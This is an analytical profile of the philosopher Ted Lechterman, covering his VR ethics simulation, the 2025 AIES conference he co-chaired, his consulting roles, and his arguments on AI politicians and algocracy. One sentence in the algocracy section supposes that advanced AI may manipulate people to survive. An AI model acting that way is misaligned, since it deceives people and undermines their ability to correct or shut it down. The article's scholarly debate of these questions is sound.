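IE University Publishing's *The Ethical Crossroads of Emerging Technologies* describes a virtual-reality simulation that Lechterman developed with the publisher. A student wears a headset and enters two separate stories, filmed in 360 degrees from the point of view of the person in charge. One is set in a courtroom and concerns algorithms in the legal system, particularly biased facial recognition. The other is set in a war room and concerns weapons that use AI. In each, the student must choose between two options and then sees the consequences. The class discusses the choices afterwards. The headset part takes 25 minutes, according to INSEAD's page of the same title, which lists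 the simulation among the French business school's own virtual-reality materials.

INSEAD's list of learning aims includes spotting the ethical assumptions that "may lurk within design and application choices". A simulation told from the inside seems well suited to that, because the student has to act before seeing all the assumptions. But the format leaves out the question of who should decide, which is central to Lechterman's course and his earlier work. In the simulation, one person has to make the decision and cannot put it to a legislature or to the people affected, so the class discussion has to raise those possibilities.

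A follow-up case, IE University Publishing's *The Ethical Crossroads of Emerging Technologies: Your Role in AI Regulation*, addresses the question of authority more directly. The 90-minute case covers biometric surveillance in airports, which involves privacy, security and state power.

Thousands of IE students have used the simulation. Its one outright win among the awards below came from the university's own contest:

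- **IE Case Contest, 2024:** winner, Most Innovative Learning Material
- **QS Reimagine Education Awards, 2024:** shortlisted for Nurturing Values and Ethics
- **Learning Technologies Awards, 2024:** finalist for Best Use of Simulations or Virtual Environments for Learning
- **UNESCO King Hamad Bin Isa Al-Khalifa Prize:** finalist

The organisers' categories appear in IE University Publishing's *The Ethical Crossroad of Emerging Technologies* (2024) and in IE University's report on the London awards (2024). The UNESCO listing comes from INSEAD.

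According to an October 2025 biography, the *Financial Times* and the Spanish government have recognised Lechterman's innovations in teaching, but the biography names no award from either. The newspaper did honour an IE simulation in 2024, but this was *Eye in the Storm*, a simulation about climate change by Isabela del Alcázar and Gonzalo Delacámara (*IE University, Recognized by the Financial Times for its Educational Innovation*, 2024).

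### The 2025 conference in Madrid

The largest event Lechterman has helped to run at IE is the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence and the Association for Computing Machinery organise it each year. He co-chaired the eighth edition with Kush Varshney of IBM Research. It was held in Madrid from 20 to 22 October 2025 and was the first in continental Europe.

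Reviewers considered 748 papers and accepted 238, both records, according to AIES's *The Program Guide for the Eighth AAAI/ACM Conference* (2025). They had considered 468 the year before and 162 at the first conference, in 2018. The 2025 acceptance rate was 32%, higher than the 29% in 2023 (68 of 237), although Lechterman and Varshney wrote in their welcome that the selection was the most competitive to date. IE University (2025) says more than 275 research teams attended, but doesn't explain why that exceeds the number of accepted papers.

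Lechterman chaired the main policy panel, on alternatives to the European Union's way of regulating AI. The "Brussels effect" in its title is the tendency of EU rules to spread abroad because companies find it easier to follow one strict standard everywhere. The panel compared the EU's approach with others, such as industry self-regulation and public participation, and discussed how much authority experts should have. Another panel covered how to teach AI ethics, and to whom.

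The sponsors included Google, IBM, Lenovo and JPMorgan Chase, as well as the US National Science Foundation. Although AI companies helped fund this conference on AI ethics, its programme shows little sign of the funder influence that worried Lechterman in *The Tyranny of Generosity*. The opening session included a paper on reclaiming AI policy from "capitalist capture" and another that offered tech workers a guide to resistance. Sponsorship could still matter in less visible ways, for instance by making organisers wary of losing a sponsor the following year. The co-chairs said the money kept registration fees low and supported the student programme.

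The conference was the centrepiece of IE's first AI Ethics Week, which closed with an event for philosophers and people from industry. Páez gave the keynote, and representatives of OpenAI, Lenovo and UNESCO sat on a panel.

### Consulting and professional service

Lechterman also advises organisations for pay. He has been a senior associate at Principia Advisory, an ethics consultancy in Switzerland, since 2019. Principia's *Ted Lechterman* lists him as a co-author of *Digital Ethics for Tech Professionals*.

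Accounts differ on his role at Compass Ethics, the American consultancy he disclosed in the article on the Facebook boycott. The 2025 conference programme listed him as managing director. IE University's 2026 profile, the most recent account, describes him as an advisor to the firm, but its list of posts still has him as Director and Expert Lead for Technology and Social Impact from 2022 to the present. The profile names no clients of either consultancy. Because he also writes about the responsibilities of technology companies, readers of that work have reason to ask whether any of those companies pay for his advice.

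Among political theorists, he is an officer of the Political Theory Standing Group of the European Consortium for Political Research.

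## Arguments about AI and democracy

In 2021 IE University's Center for the Governance of Change surveyed people in several countries about replacing at least some politicians with AI. The idea was supported by 51% of respondents in Europe and more than 75% in China, but only 40% in the United States and 31% in Britain. In *The Philosophical Challenges of Augmenting Democracy with AI* (2023), Lechterman reads these results as a sign that people are dissatisfied with their institutions and excited about new technology.

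The poll can't separate those two motives, because a voter who despises parliament and one who admires software may give the same answer. The phrase "some politicians" could also mean anything from one seat to nearly all of them. The Chinese figure is the hardest to interpret, because China doesn't choose its leaders in competitive elections. The survey also predates ChatGPT, so few respondents had talked to a capable AI system. It does show that the idea had wide appeal. Lechterman asked whether it deserves that appeal in an August 2021 blog post, "Will AI Make Democracy Obsolete?"

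### What each proposal assumes

Lechterman expanded the post into *The Perfect Politician* (2024), a chapter in an Oxford University Press collection. He argues there that every plan for bringing AI into politics depends on a view of what makes democracy valuable, and that judging the plan requires judging that view.

Some people want chatbots to run for office. A chatbot named Alisa challenged Vladimir Putin for the Russian presidency in 2018, and developers in New Zealand built one named SAM with similar aims. Supporters of chatbot politicians blame democracy's troubles on human weaknesses such as fatigue, ignorance and dishonesty. Lechterman replied that they underestimate the job, which also involves bargaining with opponents, managing staff, sitting on committees and meeting people with conflicting interests. He allowed that an advanced AI agent might do all this one day, but thought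 it inconceivable that a chatbot could do so unsupervised. AI agents can now carry out long and complicated tasks, which weakens his objection about skill but not his worry that nobody could hold such a politician accountable.

The physicist César Hidalgo would replace all politicians with bots. Each citizen would train one, and the bots would negotiate to write and approve laws. The plan appeals to people who think true democracy is direct and that societies elect representatives only because millions of citizens cannot meet and vote on everything. Lechterman doubts that representatives serve only to pass on citizens' preferences. Since Plato, many philosophers have considered politics a difficult art, and leaving it to people with a talent for it frees everyone else for other work. Representatives must also compete for the approval of all their constituents, whereas direct democracy may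 favour citizens with more education and spare time.

In *Future Politics* (2018), Jamie Susskind imagines a "data democracy" in which governments use data on people's travel, purchases, searches and even metabolic rates to learn what they want. Susskind would give the results to politicians, but Lechterman points out that a computer could turn them into policy by itself. Data democracy fits the aggregative theory of democracy, on which a political system should measure citizens' preferences accurately and combine them fairly. But behaviour is poor evidence of what people value. A smoker who buys cigarettes every day may still vote for a tobacco tax. Other preferences rest on ignorance or hatred, and it is unclear why a government should count them equally. Lechterman's most basic objection is that data democracy leaves out public debate, in which people test their opinions and sometimes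 change them.

Lechterman discusses algocracy, or rule by algorithms, by imagining an "algocrat" that has analysed all existing digital content, from Confucius to restaurant menus, and governs by its own judgement of justice and the common good. It could consult citizens' preferences, but it would decide which ones deserved weight.

### Why democracy might become obsolete

Lechterman uses the algocrat to test the main philosophical defences of democracy. His argument has four premises:

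1. If democracy is valuable only for its results, people should replace it with any system that reliably achieves better ones.
2. AI may one day reliably achieve better results.
3. If democracy is valuable because it prevents some people from ranking above others, rule by a machine outside society could do the same.
4. Democracy also lets people live under laws of their own making, but they might reasonably give this up for a large gain in justice.

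If all four are true, none of these defences clearly rules out algocracy.

Instrumentalists defend democracy by its results, arguing that democracies tend to respect human rights, settle conflicts peacefully and become prosperous. Lechterman thinks a consistent instrumentalist would have a moral obligation to hand power to an algocrat that did these things better. An instrumentalist could reply that taking part in politics makes people better informed and more tolerant, a result that no machine can achieve on their behalf. But this reply justifies only participation, not self-government, because an algocrat could set up local councils for citizens to run and still keep the final decision for itself.

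Some familiar technical objections to the premise about better results are that AI systems have biases, attackers can hack them, and advanced ones may manipulate people to survive. Lechterman sets these aside as problems that engineers might overcome. Disagreement about what counts as a better result is harder to overcome. Citizens could check whether an algocrat had reduced infant mortality, but not whether it had struck the right balance between liberty and equality, because they disagree about that balance themselves. A philosopher can assume in a thought experiment that the algocrat judges well, but people deciding whether to give it power would need evidence, and on such questions they'd have only their own contested judgement.

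Egalitarian defenders of democracy argue that unequal political power marks some people as wiser or worthier than others. Lechterman answers that an algocrat would not live among citizens or claim social privileges, so obeying it need not make anyone inferior to a fellow human. But the people who build the algocrat, and perhaps decide when to repair it or switch it off, would have far more power than other citizens. Preventing anyone from interfering with it would remove that inequality, but would also leave no way to correct its mistakes.

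Lechterman raised a related objection in January 2024, when he debated the Spanish philosopher Daniel Innerarity in Barcelona. Notes on the event, gutierrez-rubi.es' *¿La IA salvará la democracia o la destruirá?* (2024), describe algocracy as Lechterman's own proposal, although in his writing it is a thought experiment. He said that republican theory counts against it. This theory aims to free people from domination, which means subjection to someone else's unchecked power, and citizens would be subject to the algocrat. He said the only solution would be to guarantee that its decisions followed the collective interest. But someone would have to enforce that guarantee. Unless citizens could overrule the algocrat, in which case they would still govern in the end, they would have to rely on it to act in their interest.

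That leaves the value of living under laws of one's own making. Some philosophers argue that people would feel alienated from a society run by machines, however well it was run. A sceptic could answer that a citizen who has always voted for the losing side may not see the laws as her own either. But even if most adults today would accept rule by an algocrat, their children would grow up under one they had never chosen. Lechterman leaves open how much weight self-rule deserves.

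He concludes that defenders of democracy need a better explanation of why people should govern themselves even if a machine would govern more competently and without creating a ruling class. He does not supply one, but suggests that democracy's value may come from several factors together. If so, the argument from algocracy is less threatening than it looks, because defences that are insufficient alone could still be sufficient together.

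### Three futures, and one bot per citizen

Lechterman presented a shorter version of these ideas in *Could AI replace politicians?* (2025), an article for The Conversation, a website where academics write for the public. The article leaves out data democracy and describes three possible futures.

| Future | Benefit | Danger |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots hold elected office | They are hard to tempt with money or glory, and can talk to everyone at once | They make things up, have biases and cannot take responsibility for decisions |
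| Citizens' AI agents negotiate the laws | People get a direct say without needing spare time or legal expertise | The experts who design the algorithms become the real "kingmakers" |
| Algorithms govern alone | They might make reliably better decisions than people | Society may lose autonomy, responsibility and deliberation |

Lechterman makes a new argument about kingmakers, that the designers of Hidalgo's system would need authority from the public and could probably get it only through a vote. Citizens would then be choosing representatives again, this time to write software instead of laws.

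Three months later, Liat Lavi of the Bezalel Academy of Arts and Design in Jerusalem defended a plan much like Hidalgo's. *One Person, One Bot* (Lavi, 2025) cites Lechterman among those who had discussed the idea. Each citizen would have an AI agent that knew their political views, moral intuitions and spending priorities, and the agent would vote on every bill. Its owner could decide how much freedom to give it and step in on any issue. Lavi compares the agent to a lawyer, who serves a client's interests with expertise the client lacks.

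Even perfectly faithful agents could produce bad laws. Suppose a country has three equal groups of voters and three bills, which would cut taxes, protect current spending and ban new borrowing:

| | Cut taxes | Protect spending | Ban borrowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | Yes | No | Yes |
| Group B | No | Yes | Yes |
| Group C | Yes | Yes | No |
| **Result** | **Passes** | **Passes** | **Passes** |

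Each group's position makes sense, but if the budget starts out balanced, the government can't carry out all three laws, so somebody has to negotiate a package. Hidalgo's bots would try to negotiate one, but in Barcelona Innerarity doubted that they would succeed. He said that experts often know one another's positions well and still fail to agree, which is why politicians have to step in.

Lavi worries that under her own plan, people who give opinions without bearing responsibility for them may be capricious, so she would keep a constitution that is hard to change. She also worries that propagandists could mislead the agents through the online sources they read. Her argument about privacy is less convincing. She notes that many people now share their politics on social media, and suggests that people may no longer need anonymity once power is widely spread. But a secret ballot also protects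 people from employers and relatives, and those who post their opinions choose which ones to reveal.

Her most serious worry is that only powerful people could introduce the system, which would take away their power. She answers with a version of Pascal's wager, arguing that present politics is leading to disaster, so even a slim chance of something much better makes the model worth developing. The wager leaves out a third outcome, in which a government builds the agents and keeps control of them. That could be worse than never building them, and it is close to Lechterman's fear about the designers.

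Others worry about how the agents would affect their owners. The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *Ten Ways AI Will Change Democracy*, expects AI proxies to greatly increase participation but discourage people from trying to understand politics. The political scientist David Altman sees a similar risk in existing forms of direct democracy, such as citizen-initiated referendums. In *The AI Democracy Dilemma* (2026), he argues that AI makes these cheaper and more frequent by drafting laws and personalising campaigns. He fears "Automated Plebiscites" and would prefer to use AI to improve deliberation.

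### Innerarity on citizens and consumers

Innerarity, who holds a chair in AI and democracy at the European University Institute in Florence, questions whether a machine could govern better than people can. In *Artificial Intelligence and Democracy* (2024), a report for UNESCO, he argues that algorithms find ways to reach goals that someone has already set, whereas in politics people argue about what the goals should be. Software can shorten the average journey across a city, for instance, but residents have to decide whether shorter journeys matter more than quiet streets.

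Innerarity thinks algorithmic government treats citizens as consumers. In his view, it infers what they want from their past behaviour and at best lets them confirm that they are satisfied, without asking what kind of society they would like. Lechterman moderated a public session on the report at UNESCO's policy dialogue in Paris. According to IE University's summary, Innerarity believes AI reduces people to "data points" and treats them as "passive consumers".

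Innerarity also considers predictive algorithms conservative, because they rest on the assumption that the future will repeat the past. A model trained on how Americans travelled and shopped in 1950 would have learned racial segregation as a regular pattern, with little sign that millions of people wanted to end it. But he thinks AI can help government officials understand public preferences and evaluate policies, especially where they have plenty of data and the options are clear.

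Lechterman agrees with much of this, since he too thinks that online behaviour is a poor guide to what people value. In Barcelona he and Innerarity disagreed mainly about how long machines' limits would last. Innerarity argued that machines lack the common sense that lets people grasp context, humour and irony and act on little information. He concluded that democracy would survive because human and machine knowledge are so different. Lechterman replied that researchers were already developing AI that incorporates emotions. Innerarity conceded that his position might change if they succeeded, though he regretted the urge to make machines copy people.

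Since then, language models have become good at context and irony, which favours Lechterman's side of that exchange. The title of a later UOC interview, *Common sense is the great difference between human and artificial intelligence*, shows that Innerarity has kept to his view. But his report also contains an argument that does not depend on what machines can do. Even if algorithms could take over political decisions completely, he writes, the legitimacy of those decisions would still have to come from people's free political will. If that is right, no algocrat could replace democracy, however intelligent it was. Innerarity asserts this principle more than he explains it, though, and Lechterman finds such an explanation missing from democratic theory.

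### *Recoding Democracy*

Polity Press listed Lechterman's *Recoding Democracy: AI and the Fight for Our Democratic Future* for publication on 26 November 2026. According to the publisher's description, the book covers both democratic control of AI and the use of AI in democracy.

Lechterman had already argued in his exchange with Saunders-Hastings that wider access and more popular input do not by themselves make AI democratic. According to Polity, he holds in the book that people subject to AI systems should have fair opportunities for ongoing, deliberative public oversight. A single referendum on a company's rules would not meet that standard because it happens only once, nor would regular opinion polls, because participants don't exchange reasons.

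Under any such view, it is hard to decide who counts as subject to a system. When a welfare office scores claims by computer, the claimants are easy to identify. But a general-purpose chatbot may have users in more than a hundred countries, and it also affects people who never use it, such as translators who lose work. No existing public body represents all of them.

According to Polity, Lechterman defends representative democracy "selectively reinforced by AI" rather than direct democracy run by AI. He may have in mind tools like the Habermas Machine, which he praised in an article for The Conversation. This AI mediator helped trial groups find common ground on divisive issues. Participants write their opinions, the system drafts a statement they might all accept, and they criticise the draft so that the system can improve it. Lavi sees it as a drawback that people using such tools must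 still read and write for themselves, because this limits how many can take part, but for anyone who values deliberation, that effort is much of the benefit.

The publisher, Polity, also says that the book offers a way to strengthen democracy's foundations against rule by machines, the task that Lechterman left open in 2024. In Polity's view, the book's boldest thesis is that AI citizenship is possible, meaning that some artificial agents could belong to a political community and have rights and duties. Lechterman considers what justice between human and artificial citizens would require.

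Whether an AI could qualify for membership depends on the test. *On AI Personhood Without Sentience*, a conference talk, rejects the common view that the test is whether the AI can feel anything. It starts from John Rawls's political conception of the person, which centres on the capacities for a sense of justice and for a conception of a good life. It argues that an agent without feelings could have both, and that developers will be able to build such an agent in the near term.

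Mistakes about AI citizenship could be harmful. In *Debatable AI Persons*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel imagines AI systems that are 15% likely to be conscious persons with full rights. A society that treated them as equals would have to rescue two of them before one human in an emergency, and give them a way to gain the vote. Because software is easy to copy, a company in a country with 40 million human voters could also run 41 million copies of one artificial citizen and outvote everyone else. Giving all the copies one vote between them would prevent this, but courts would then have to decide when two copies had become different citizens.

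AI citizenship also affects the argument for algocracy. Lechterman's answer to egalitarians was that an algocrat would be outside society, so its rule need not place any member above the rest. But an AI that could be a citizen might be a member of society, and its rule would then give one member power over all the others, which is what egalitarians object to in a monarchy. Anyone who accepts that advanced AI systems could be citizens therefore has an extra reason to oppose letting one govern alone.
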